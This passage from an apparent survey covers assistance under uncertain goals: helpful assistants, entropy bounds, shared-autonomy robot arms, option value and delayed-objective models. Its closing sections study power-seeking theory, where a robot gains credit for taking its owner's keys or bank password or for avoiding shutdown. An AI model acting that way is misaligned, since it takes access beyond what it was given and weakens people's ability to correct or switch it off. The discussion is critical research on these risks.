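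Fern and colleagues also used simulated people to test whether searching further ahead would help. In the doorman game, a search three moves deep raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but the time per action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. The simulated doorman users behaved exactly as the assistant's model predicted, which favors a search that relies on that model. In the kitchen, the deeper search made no significant difference. Averaging over goals therefore gave most of the benefit in a small fraction of the computing time.

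### Scoring the help

Freedman and colleagues measure helpfulness by the number of actions an assistant saves a person. Dividing that number by the actions the person would need alone makes savings on different tasks comparable. In their blueberry pie example, the assistant cuts the person's steps from nine to six, which scores 3, or 0.33 in relative terms. The doorman cuts the person's actions from 750 to 339, which scores 411, or 0.55.

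A third score, normalised helpfulness, divides the saving by the largest saving any helper could have made. That maximum is 78%, so the doorman's 55% scores about 0.7, while opening doors at random scores about 0.32. This score is fairer when even a perfect assistant could not save much.

The pie example counts the steps until the pie is ready, with both partners working at once, while the doorman example counts only the person's own actions. Freedman and colleagues warn that counting only the person's effort gives the best score to a robot that does everything itself. A robot that does nothing has a helpfulness of 0, and one that keeps dropping the flour can have negative helpfulness. The rule of comparing action with a noop therefore amounts to acting when expected helpfulness is positive.

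In one simulation, a person needed ten steps to make a blueberry pie alone and six with a robot helping from the start. When the robot only watched for the first two steps, until it had identified the recipe, the pair still finished in six because they could share the remaining work in time.

In another simulation, a robot could help with oatmeal, cereal or waffles, either at once or after watching for a moment. The robot was more helpful on average when Freedman and colleagues allowed it a higher risk of failure, because it started sooner. But they ended a run as soon as a wrong guess made it fail, so the scores don't include the work of clearing away the wrong breakfast.

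### How hard the exact problem is

The short-sighted method matters partly because the best policy is hard to compute. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect on the world. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. For general POMDPs with predictable effects, the same question is only NP-complete, which researchers believe is easier. The assistant's problem is harder because the person's choices may be random.

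Their proof turns a logical formula into an assistance problem. The person sets half of the formula's variables at random, the assistant sets the other half, and the hidden goal is one of the formula's clauses. The assistant can be sure of its reward only if it can make every clause true whatever the person does. It can't learn anything about the goal from her moves until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, since real people's actions are usually good evidence of what they want.

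They therefore defined a narrower class, the helper action MDP. Each of the person's actions has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she is about to use. If the assistant offers a helper action that suits her goal, she accepts it and gains 1. Otherwise she carries on at no loss. The general problem stays PSPACE-complete even here if the world itself behaves randomly. In predictable worlds the results depend on how many actions the person finds equally acceptable:

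| Acceptable actions per goal in each state | Minimising the worst-case number of rejected offers |
|---|---|
| one | solvable in polynomial time |
| up to a fixed number k | NP-complete |

If only one action is acceptable, the person does the same thing whatever the assistant offers. The offer can't affect what the assistant learns, so a short-sighted rule also gives the best expected result. If several actions are acceptable, she takes whichever of them the assistant offers, so the offer influences where she goes and what her move reveals. In the doorman game, up to two actions are acceptable at each step. Fern and Tadepalli found a policy that, starting from one corner of the grid, opens at most one wrong door whatever the goal is. Opening the door to the right first could lead to opening two wrong doors.

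### A bound for harmless help

For this class Fern and colleagues analysed a rule simpler than averaging. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that are still possible and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their original probabilities p(g). Its loss, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is the number of offers the person rejects. They proved that the expected loss is at most the entropy of the goal distribution,

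expected rejections ≤ Σ_g p(g) · log₂(1/p(g)).

The proof tracks the total probability of the goals still on the list, which falls by at least half each time the person rejects an offer. If the offer suited goals with at least half of that total, the rejection removes them all, so at most half remains. If it suited goals with less than half, the action she took instead suited goals with no more probability, because otherwise the assistant would have offered that action. Only goals that this action suits can stay on the list, so less than half remains. After n rejections, the total is at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g is always on the list, so p(g) ≤ 1/2ⁿ and n ≤ log₂(1/p(g)). The average of this bound over the goals is the entropy.

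For three equally likely goals, the bound on rejections is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Rejections come in whole numbers, so a person never rejects more than one offer in a task. The average in the grid example above was 0.67. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the bound on the average falls to 0.92. The bound doesn't grow with the length of the task, so it is the same whether a person has to pass two doors or two hundred.

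The assistant can limit its rejected offers even without accurate probabilities. If it treats all N goals as equally likely, the person will reject at most log₂ N offers, which for 226 goals means at most seven. No method can do much better in every case. If eight equally likely goals lie at the ends of a path that forks three times, any assistant has an even chance of being wrong at each fork, so it will average 1.5 rejections, half of the bound of 3. Fern and Tadepalli find entropy a satisfying measure because it is also the amount of information the person would have to give the assistant to identify her goal.

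### What harmlessness leaves out

The kitchen game falls outside this class, because someone has to put a wrong ingredient back. When wrong help creates extra work, an assistant that always offers something can do worse than no assistant at all, so it must again compare each action with doing nothing. Even in the doorman and folder tests, Fern and colleagues claim only that wrong help adds no physical effort. Fern and Tadepalli count Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip" among the systems that fit the model, since the user has the final say. Its reputation suggests that having to ignore unwanted help is also a burden.

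The class also assumes a competent person who recognises useful help and always takes it. But some students in the doorman game kept to a fixed path regardless of which doors were open, while others were more flexible. Fern and Tadepalli also acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to assume a person ignores the assistant. Someone who expects help might wait for a door to open, and an assistant that treats her pause as evidence about her goal could infer the wrong one.

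The most important restriction for acting early is that a helper action can affect only the reward for the person's next action, not the state of the world after that. A pie crust that sits on the counter until Alice comes home changes that later state, so the entropy bound doesn't apply to it. The hidden-goal model has no such restriction, and its averaged scores can still give an assistant a reason to make the crust, but with no guarantee on how much the assistant might lose.

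## A robot arm that helps before it knows which object is wanted

The assistants that Fern and colleagues built chose from a short list of actions, such as opening a door or fetching an ingredient. A robot arm moves continuously and has to adjust its help many times a second. Some disabled people steer such an arm with a joystick to pick up a cup or a bite of food. The joystick has two axes, but the robot's hand can move along three axes and rotate around three, so the person has to keep switching between modes that each control two of these six motions. In shared autonomy, the robot adds its own movements to the person's. To do this usefully, it has to work out from the person's steering which object they want.

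### Waiting for a confident guess

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, use the name "predict-then-act" for the usual approach, in which the robot predicts a single goal and helps only once it is confident. In a common version, which Dragan and Srinivasa described in 2013, the arm carries out a blend of two commands,

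α · a + (1 − α) · u,

where u is the person's joystick command, a is the robot's best movement towards the predicted goal, and α grows with the robot's confidence. When Javdani and colleagues tested this method, they based the confidence on the distance from the hand to the nearest object and set it to zero beyond a certain distance. The person therefore did the first part of the task alone.

This learn-then-act pipeline reruns many times a second but withholds help until its estimate of the goal is good. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) notes that most existing systems still infer the goal and decide how to help in separate steps.

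Blending also combines the person's and the robot's commands without checking the result. If the person steers left around a vase while the robot plans to pass it on the right, the average of the two commands may send the arm into the vase. In *SAPS* (2026), 14 people shared control of a simulated arm with a pretrained robot model. When the person and the model each had a fixed half of the control, they completed 44% of the trials, the same as people steering alone. When people instead took over from the model about a third of the time, they completed 65.5%.

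### Averaging over the objects

Javdani and colleagues average over the possible goals, as Fern and colleagues' assistants did, so the arm can start with movements that help with several objects. This averaging approximates the exact solution of a POMDP whose hidden state is the wanted object.

Let s be the position of the arm and b(g) the probability that the person wants object g. V_g(s) is the best total reward the arm can still earn if it knows that she wants g, and Q_g(s, a) is the same total if it makes movement a first. Leaving out the discount factor, the exact value of a movement is

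Q*(b, a) = Σ_g b(g) · r_g(s, a) + E[V*(b′)],

where b′ is the belief after the person's next command. The last term is the hard one. V*(b′) is the value of the best plan for a robot that may still be unsure, and computing it exactly is infeasible when positions and movements are continuous.

Javdani and colleagues replace V*(b′) with Σ_g b′(g) · V_g(s′), the value the robot would expect if it learned the goal on reaching the next position s′. In this sum each goal contributes its own best outcome, so b′ no longer affects what the robot does. It only supplies weights, and Bayes' rule guarantees that the updated beliefs average out to the current one. The result is

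Q(b, a) = Σ_g b(g) · (r_g(s, a) + E[V_g(s′)]) = Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(s, a).

This is the same change of order as in the pie example. The rule calculates its score as if the robot will choose after getting an answer, whether or not one will come, so the score is never below the exact value.

To compute Q_g quickly, Javdani and colleagues also assume that the person lets go of the joystick and the arm finishes alone. If an object can be grasped in several ways, the arm uses the grasp it can reach with the lowest total penalty. With a simple penalty based on distance, they could update the belief and the help 50 times a second.

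### Two cups side by side

Suppose two cups stand 18 cm apart, and the robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of the midpoint between them, 41 cm from each cup. The robot treats both cups as equally likely to be the one wanted and tries to minimise the average distance left to travel. If the hand moves 10 cm straight ahead, it will be 31.3 cm from either cup. If it moves 10 cm towards the left cup, it will be 31.0 cm from that cup and 32.2 cm from the other, an average of 31.6 cm. Moving straight ahead is therefore best, but moving left is only 0.3 cm worse on average, and either move is more than 9 cm better than staying still.

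A real arm can move in any direction, and Javdani and colleagues have it follow the slope of the averaged score. In this example, that means drawing an arrow of length 1 from the hand to each cup, multiplying each arrow by its cup's probability, and adding the results.

| Distance still to go forward | Probability of left cup | Help forward | Help to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0 |
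| 40 cm | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 12 cm | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 12 cm | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0 cm | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 cm | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |

The arm gives the same forward help whatever its belief, because both cups need it. The sideways help depends on the belief and, for a given belief, grows as the hand gets closer. Once the hand is directly between two equally likely cups, the arrows cancel and the arm stops helping. Javdani and colleagues plot the same contrast for their own arm, which gives no help directly between two goals until one becomes more likely, but moves forward from further back even when neither goal is more likely.

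The person's pushes also give little evidence of which cup she wants until the arm is near the cups. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, the value of a push is the progress it makes towards her cup, and she pushes straight at the left one. From 40 cm back, the two cups lie in similar directions, so one push raises the probability of the left cup only from 0.5 to 0.55. From 12 cm back, one push raises the probability to 0.81. A robot that waits until it is 80% sure would need eight such pushes at the longer distance and one at the shorter. By moving forward, the averaging arm also makes her next push more informative, although its rule does not count this as a benefit.

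### A question that costs 1

Suppose the robot's hand is directly between the cups and the person has let go of the joystick. The right cup is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one 0. The robot can ask her which she wants, which subtracts 1 point, or wait a moment, which subtracts 0.1. She will answer if asked but otherwise do nothing.

| Action now | Score under the rule | True value |
|---|---|---|
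| grasp either cup | 5 | 5 |
| ask, then grasp | 9 | 9 |
| wait | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The true value of waiting is 8.9 because the best the robot can do after waiting is ask. The rule scores it at 9.9 because it assumes that the robot will know the goal a moment later anyway. The robot therefore waits, learns nothing, faces the same three scores again, and keeps waiting for as long as she stays silent. Reducing the penalty for asking helps only if it falls below the penalty for waiting.

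The same error can make the robot pass up a safe option. Suppose it can't ask, but it can push both cups within her reach, which is worth 7. Pushing the cups is now the best it can do, but the rule still scores waiting at 9.9.

Javdani and colleagues accept this limit because they expect the person to keep steering, so the robot gets information without having to seek it. An arm that tried to gather information might move its hand to wherever the person's next push would reveal most, even if she didn't want to go there. The researchers also cite earlier findings that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers. Their reasoning is weaker if the arm helps so well that people stop steering, because the arm then depends on them to take the joystick again when the choice has to be made.

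### Grasping a cup and spearing a marshmallow

Javdani and colleagues first compared averaging with blending in a simple grasping task. Ten people with experience in robotics used each method to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with averaging and moved the joystick significantly less.

However, the participants leaned towards blending. Their mean preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for averaging. When rating how much they wanted to use each method, they gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and averaging 4.1. With so few people, neither result was statistically significant, but they felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant noticed that averaging was a little faster but still disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own".

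The joystick records suggest a reason. Some people who preferred averaging mostly let the arm move on its own and corrected it only to choose the object. One never pushed along one axis because the arm was already moving along it towards all three objects. People who preferred blending often pushed against the averaging arm. One person's pushes would have opposed the help even if the robot had known the right object. The robot allowed for uncertainty about which object she wanted, but not about how she wanted to reach it.

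The feeding task was harder. Participants steered a fork over one of three bites of food on a plate. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed the results of 22. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct steering, blending, averaging and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

Averaging took a mean of 18.5 seconds. The blending robot first became confident enough to help after 29.4 seconds, and it gave no help 69% of the time. Blending reduced joystick movement but did not differ significantly from direct steering in success, time or mode switches. Averaging was significantly faster and more successful than either, and eight of the 22 people never switched modes while using it.

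The arm had to turn the fork downwards before it could spear anything, and doing this by hand took several tedious mode switches. All three bites required this turn, so it served the same purpose as Alice's pie crust, and the averaging arm made it at the start. Many people barely touched the joystick until the fork was near the food, then steered it to the bite they wanted, so the robot got this information just when it needed it. The blending robot became confident about which bite was wanted only after the person had turned the fork herself.

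This time people liked averaging significantly more than blending and ranked it higher. Javdani and colleagues suggest that people gave up control more willingly because doing so spared them the mode switches. The grasping study also differed in using only people who knew robotics. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but people tended to rank it below direct steering. One complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

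If the averaging arm's camera misjudged the position of a bite, the arm kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

Both studies may understate what a predict-then-act robot can do, because the blending method calculated confidence from distance alone. A robot with better evidence could start helping earlier.

### Stamping the boxes someone else is wrapping

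The rule also works when a robot has its own task to do alongside a person. In a gift-wrapping study, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot, HERB, stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. For each box the person might be reaching for, HERB's Q_g was the value of heading for the best of the other boxes. If she reached towards two neighbouring boxes, HERB could start towards the other two before knowing which one she would take.

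Javdani and colleagues compared averaging with two other methods. In one, the robot followed a fixed random order. In the other, predict-then-act, it chose a box once it was 50% sure which box was the person's. They recruited 28 people and analysed data from 26.

| Method | Robot's working time | Total time | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed order | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 |
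| predict-then-act | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 |
| averaging | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 |

Averaging avoided every collision but was significantly slower than both alternatives. Its continual replanning slowed the arm's movements, while the predict-then-act robot could use a faster motion planner. That robot also stopped watching the person once it had chosen a box, so some of its collisions probably came from this rather than from predicting a single goal. People were idle for 0.46 seconds with averaging and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order. Their ratings of the robot depended on whether there had been a collision, and the method made no significant further difference.

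### Showing a guess, and reading one from the eyes

Moving straight ahead helps with either cup but hides which one the robot predicts the person will choose. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, tested an arm that exaggerates its direction so that the person can see its guess. Fifteen people steered the arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. The exaggerated movements took 11.1 seconds, compared with 9.9 for ordinary help, but people used 27% less joystick effort and rated the arm as more intuitive (8.3 out of 10, compared with 5.1).

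In a simulated version with 20 people, Liu and colleagues paused each trial halfway and asked them whether the robot had understood. People said yes in 38% of trials with ordinary help and in at least 96% with exaggerated movements. People who see the arm heading for the right box can let go of the joystick. But some found the strongest exaggeration too assertive, and the researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong.

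Both arms in this study helped with the single most likely goal, so the results do not test averaging. They do point to a benefit of showing the person the arm's guess, which the averaging rule leaves out. The rule's Q_g values assume that the arm can finish alone once the goal is known, so they include no benefit from showing the guess or from asking the person what she wants.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, combined averaging with the older caution about acting on a weak guess. Their arm chooses movements that minimise

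H · (distance from the person's command) + (1 − H) · Σ_g b(g) · (distance from g),

with squared distances and a separate term for the hand's rotation. H is the entropy of the belief, scaled to be 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. With two equally likely cups, H is 1 and the arm only follows the joystick, even though moving forward would suit both. At 0.8 for one cup, H is still 0.72.

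This caution has little downside if good evidence comes early. By combining eye-tracking data with people's steering, the robot reached 90% confidence in the target after 2.6 seconds on average. Twenty people picked items out of a crowded container with this method and two others.

| How the arm helps | Time per item | Felt in control (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| by belief, more as confidence grows | 4.4 s | 5.65 |
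| only near a target named in advance | 11.2 s | 5.80 |
| towards all items, weighted by distance | 24.7 s | 3.10 |

The slowest method resembles averaging, but it weighted each item by how close it was and did not account for what the person was trying to do. In a crowded container, it often pulled the arm towards the wrong item. The method that was given the target in advance took more than twice as long as the fastest one, yet people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

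Only the fastest method used gaze, so Genua and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gain came from how the arm weighted its goals. Their result fits the pie example, where starting early helped less the sooner Alice could answer. An arm that learns the target within three seconds has little to gain from moving before then, while the blending robot in the feeding study, which needed 29.4 seconds, had a great deal to gain from an early start.

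### People who change how they steer

Javdani and colleagues assume that a person steers as she would without help. They update the robot's belief about which object she wants only from her joystick commands, not from how the robot's hand moves. Otherwise the arm's own movement towards a cup would count as evidence that she wanted it, and the robot would become more confident in its first guess just by acting on it.

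This precaution does not work if the help changes her commands. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, found that people's commands do change. In a computer game, 24 people used the arrow keys to steer a fast spiked ball into drifting bubbles. They played one round without help and one in which the program contributed half of the movement. In a third, the program alone moved the ball and used the keys only to infer which bubble they wanted. To help, the program averaged the best movements towards all the bubbles, weighted by the probability that the player wanted each one.

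People popped more bubbles with more help, and they said they played differently. When they shared control equally with the program, 11 of the 24 said they aimed for clusters, and 10 said they gave only a general direction and let the program do the fine steering. When the program did all the moving, 10 said they pressed keys more or less at random. The recorded key presses matched these accounts, since people changed direction less as the help increased. Random presses did little harm because every bubble scored the same, but they would matter more to someone who wanted one particular cup.

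People can also make their goal clearer when they change how they steer in response to the arm's help. In the two-cup example, a person who trusts the arm to go forward might push only to the left. From 40 cm back, one such push raises the robot's estimate of the probability that she wants the left cup to 0.71, compared with 0.55 for a push straight at that cup. But the estimate rises just as much if she pushes left only to find out how the arm responds.

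People do make such test movements. In a second study, Aronson and Short invited passers-by to steer a robot arm onto one of two cups of sweets while its "assistance" pulled it towards three false goals. Some of the 30 participants said they first moved the arm around to see how it reacted. Others looked for a position where the arm would stay still before they lowered it.

People picked up a cup 35% of the time in their first four attempts, with control split equally. The 16 who had succeeded at most once then got a slower arm and 80% of the control, and they succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. When later attempts at each setting are compared with earlier ones, 13 people had one more success, 13 had the same number, and four had one fewer. This improvement is small, and many participants had watched others play before their turn. Success is also weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, since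 anyone who sees the arm drift will push it back. The participants' own accounts are better evidence that they were learning how the help worked.

The false goals also show what happens when the robot's list leaves out the object a person wants. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) stresses that the choice of candidate goals is critical in shared autonomy. An averaging arm gives a missing object no weight, however the person steers. It keeps pulling towards the objects on its list, so she has to overpower it to reach the one she wants.

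## A robot that will be told its task later

People who steer a robot arm give it small hints, many times a second, about what they want. Alice's pie robot gets no hints while she is at the office, but when she comes home she tells it exactly what she wants. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli analysed this kind of waiting in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. One of their examples is an Uber driver who doesn't know the next route yet but can wait near many likely customers.

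They were mainly interested in side effects. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room may break the furniture on the way, because its designers left the furniture out of the objective. If the designers will correct the objective later, the robot can prepare by leaving the room in a state that suits many possible corrections.

### Before and after the answer

The model is an assistance game in which the human's only action is to tell the robot the complete reward function at some time t. Until then, the robot has no way to learn about θ. The time t may be random, but the robot can't influence it. The world has a finite number of states, the robot can always observe the current state, and the reward at each step depends only on that state. Once the robot knows θ, it can follow the best policy for it, so the only remaining problem is how to act before t.

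The answer is easiest to derive with two moves. The robot moves to a state s₁, Alice tells it θ, and it moves to a second state s₂. It has to choose s₁ without knowing θ, so the reward there counts at its average, R̄(s₁) = Σ_θ b(θ) · R(s₁; θ). It can choose s₂ to suit θ, so there it gets the best reward within reach. The first move is therefore worth

R̄(s₁) + γ · Σ_θ b(θ) · max R(s₂; θ),

where the maximum runs over the states the robot can reach from s₁. The first term is what s₁ is worth on average, and the second is how well the robot could do from there once it has its task.

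For longer problems, let V_θ(s) be the best total reward the robot can earn from state s if it knows θ, and let A(s) = Σ_θ b(θ) · V_θ(s) be the average of these totals. A policy is then worth

E[ Σ_{i<t} γ^i · R̄(s_i) + γ^t · A(s_t) ].

Apart from a rescaling, this is the main theorem of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli. Before t, the best policy balances average reward against the ability to carry out a range of possible tasks. If the designers have written down a rough objective, they can use it in place of R̄, and the policy then balances following this proxy against staying able to do other tasks.

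If the answer is certain to come after the next move, this rule is the same as averaging over goals, and the assumption behind that method is true.

The researchers write the second term using a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · Σ_θ b(θ) · (V_θ(s) − R(s; θ)).

POWER leaves out the reward for the current state, which the robot can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If either average reward or POWER is the same in every state, the robot should consider only the other.

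### A tree that can't be put back

Suppose Alice is away for the summer and the robot looks after her garden, where a pear tree shades the only bed. If the robot fells the tree now, it can grow vegetables worth 2 to her this season. When she returns, she will say what garden she wants from then on. The robot assigns a 60% chance to her wanting a sunny kitchen garden and a 40% chance to her wanting a shady one with the tree. The garden she wants is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 0. The robot can fell the tree at any time but can't put it back.

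| Plan | This season | Later, if the robot has to guess | Total | Later, if Alice tells it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fell the tree now | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| leave it for now | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that plans by averaging over what Alice might want, given what it knows today, expects to cut down the tree next season anyway, because she is more likely to want a sunny garden. It therefore cuts the tree down now and gains the vegetables. If its plan takes into account that Alice will answer, leaving the tree is better by 2.

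This argument comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied it to wild land that a developer could build on but never restore. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it for two periods, with the uncertainty resolved at the start of the second. If the land is still wild then, the planner can choose whichever use has turned out to be better. Analysts overlook this later choice when they replace the uncertain benefits with their averages, as Fisher says generations of them, himself included, had done.

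The amount they miss is the option value, which has the same formula as the value of Alice's answer about the pie filling. If the tree is still standing, next season's choice is worth 10 when the robot makes it after hearing her answer and 6 when it has to guess, so the option value is 4. The option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the garden robot leaves the tree because that plan has the higher average value.

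Economists also use "option value" for the total value added by the right to postpone a decision, a measure from Dixit and Pindyck's investment theory. In the garden that is only 2, because the best plan is worth 10 with Alice's answer and 8 without it. Fisher argued that this measure and the older one were equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. The older one is the value of learning if the land stays wild, while the Dixit–Pindyck measure is a net value of preserving it. In the garden they differ by the 2 points of vegetables that Alice forgoes.

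In the OECD's account of cost–benefit analysis, the adjustment depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. The chance to learn matters as much as the other two. If Alice answers with probability q, leaving the tree is worth 6 + 4q, so the robot should fell it when q is below one half.

Option value sometimes favours acting over waiting. If seedlings in the greenhouse will die without water, neglecting them is irreversible. Making the pie crust early leaves all three fillings possible, and the robot can finish whichever pie is chosen sooner than if it had stayed idle.

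### How long until the answer comes

The longer the robot waits, the more the average reward matters. If Alice stays away for k seasons and each season's vegetables are worth 2, felling the tree at once is worth 2k + 6 and leaving it is worth 10. The two plans are worth the same if she is away for two seasons, and felling is worth more if she is away longer. In the general model, discounting also makes being well prepared less valuable when the answer comes late. If the answer never comes, the best the robot can do is maximise average reward.

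Often the robot will know roughly how long to expect but not the date. If it knows only that the average wait is n steps, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli recommend assuming a constant chance p = 1/n of an answer at each step, because this builds in the least information beyond the average. The robot's situation then looks the same after every step without an answer, so its best behaviour depends only on the current state. They prove that it can treat the problem as a fully observed one with the reward

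R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · A(s)

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. In the garden, the average wait is 1/p seasons, so the robot should leave the tree if p is above one half.

This saves a lot of computation because planners can solve fully observed problems efficiently. But calculating A(s) still requires knowing how well the robot could do under each reward function it considers possible.

### Two small worlds and a thousand objectives

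Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested the idea in two grid worlds. In Options, the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck for good. In Damage, the agent has to reach the goal without bumping into a person who paces back and forth.

The baseline was an agent with the best policy for reaching the goal. The other agent used attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020. An AUP agent receives the same reward for the goal, but it also receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could do on 20 randomly generated objectives, compared with doing nothing. Neither agent saw the objectives used for testing. Each acted for ten steps, and its score was the reward it had earned under the true objective plus the most it could still earn afterwards.

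| True objective | AUP's lead in Options | AUP's lead in Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random ones, mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random ones, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| reach the goal, avoid the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| the exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

For scale, a reward of 1 at every step forever would be worth 250 with the discount factor the researchers used. AUP scored higher on 78% of the random objectives in Options but on only 49% in Damage, and they do not know why the results differ. They note that the largest leads are unsurprising, because AUP was designed to pass those tests. The last row is more informative. An agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner if that turns out to be the task, so it loses little reward by being careful for ten steps.

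These results support the score as a measure of carefulness, at least in the crate world. They don't show how a robot that maximised the score would behave, because neither agent did that, and the researchers have not derived AUP as a solution to their model. AUP also penalises the agent for any change in its abilities, including an improvement, whereas improvements count in the robot's favour under the theorem.

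### Keys, money and staying switched on

The main objection is that the robot would also get that credit for obtaining a copy of Alice's house keys, her bank password, or a way to stop anyone from switching it off. Like a pie crust, these would make the robot more able to do what Alice may ask. They help with far more tasks than a crust does, so a robot that searches for generally useful actions may rank getting them above making a crust.

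*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) explains the mechanism with a counting argument. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, "off", "room A" or "room B", and a reward function assigns them 3, 1 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. An agent that wants the best final state therefore stays on in four cases out of six, although none of the reward functions is about survival.

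POWER also depends on how many states an agent can choose among. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move freely among k states has a POWER of k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for two states and 0.9 for nine.

The theorems hold under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it acts optimally.
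- For one state to have more POWER than another, the futures it offers must include a copy of the other's futures, up to swapping pairs of states.
- For one action to be optimal more often than another, the same must hold for the futures they lead to, and the agent must have no other way of reaching those futures.
- The general result about avoiding shutdown assumes an agent that maximises its long-run average reward and can never leave the "off" state.

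"Most reward functions" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the state or action with more options as favour the other one. Every rearrangement counts equally, however strange. The authors only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they have not proved that very advanced AI will seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to an extension by Turner and Tadepalli to decision-makers that people can redirect to other goals, and another by Krakovna and Kramar to agents that learn their goals in training.

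A robot waiting for its task has POWER as part of its objective, whereas an ordinary agent seeks POWER only if its particular goal makes that worthwhile. Turner included the delayed-objective model in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He and his co-authors warn that an agent sharing our environment might prevent us from correcting it, or might move too far away for us to reach. Their model leaves out this danger because it assumes that the robot will be told its task whatever it does.

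### If Alice would mind

One reply is that θ covers everything Alice cares about, including whether she minds a robot having her bank password. Thorstad (2026) makes the point with a human example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

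The theorem can represent Alice's dislike of the robot holding the password. A(s) is an average over her possible reward functions, and those that penalise the robot for holding the password lower the value of every state in which it does. In the extreme case where the robot is certain that Alice cares only about it being off, "off" is the state with the most POWER.

Suppose taking the password would save Alice 1 point of effort if she doesn't mind, and make her 20 points worse off if she does. The robot should leave it alone if the probability that she minds is above 1/21, or about 5%. But if the robot's list of possible reward functions contains only cooking tasks, the robot assigns this zero probability, and taking the password seems to dominate waiting.

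The reply is therefore only as good as the robot's belief. Thorstad shows this by replacing the "off" state with a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, made up of many harmless states such as counting sheep. With 99 such states and independent random rewards, Dreamland has a POWER of 0.99, so the robot prefers it to a two-state room. Anyone who knows Alice would give all 99 states the same reward, which lowers Dreamland's POWER to 0.5. Thorstad uses the example to argue that we can learn little about how a real agent will behave by counting rearrangements. The example is also a reason not to give a robot random reward functions in place of a considered belief about what Alice might want.

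Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In the delayed-objective model, designers must also specify the belief over reward functions, which Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli admit is hard too. The model's rewards depend only on the current state, so Alice's objection to theft would count only if the state recorded how the robot got the password.

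The objection is also more serious for some robots than for others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends the claim that power helps with most goals, assuming that the agent maximises expected utility and the prior treats all outcomes alike. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Whether the car keys or the pantry keys give Alice's robot more power depends on the errands she may ask for. He expects the claim about power to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

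### Only what is cheap to undo

Another reply is to limit early action to steps that are easy to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. When γ is 0.996, the difference is at most 0.004. In the example with random rewards, the difference between being off and having two states to choose from was 0.17.

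This is because an agent that can get something in one step can already do almost everything it could do if it had that thing. If the robot can fetch Alice's keys whenever it needs them, taking them now saves only the time it takes to fetch them. The bound limits this advantage but doesn't remove it, and while the robot is idle, even a tiny advantage may be enough to make it act. The bound does make the condition in the first reply easier to meet. If having the password early saves only 0.1 instead of 1, a probability of about 0.5% that Alice minds is enough to stop the robot.

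This protection fails for temporary opportunities. If Alice leaves her bank account open on a laptop for one afternoon, a robot that ignores it can't come back for the password later, so the bound doesn't apply. The result also concerns only what the robot can undo, so it doesn't ensure that Alice can get her keys back or that the robot can forget a letter it has read.

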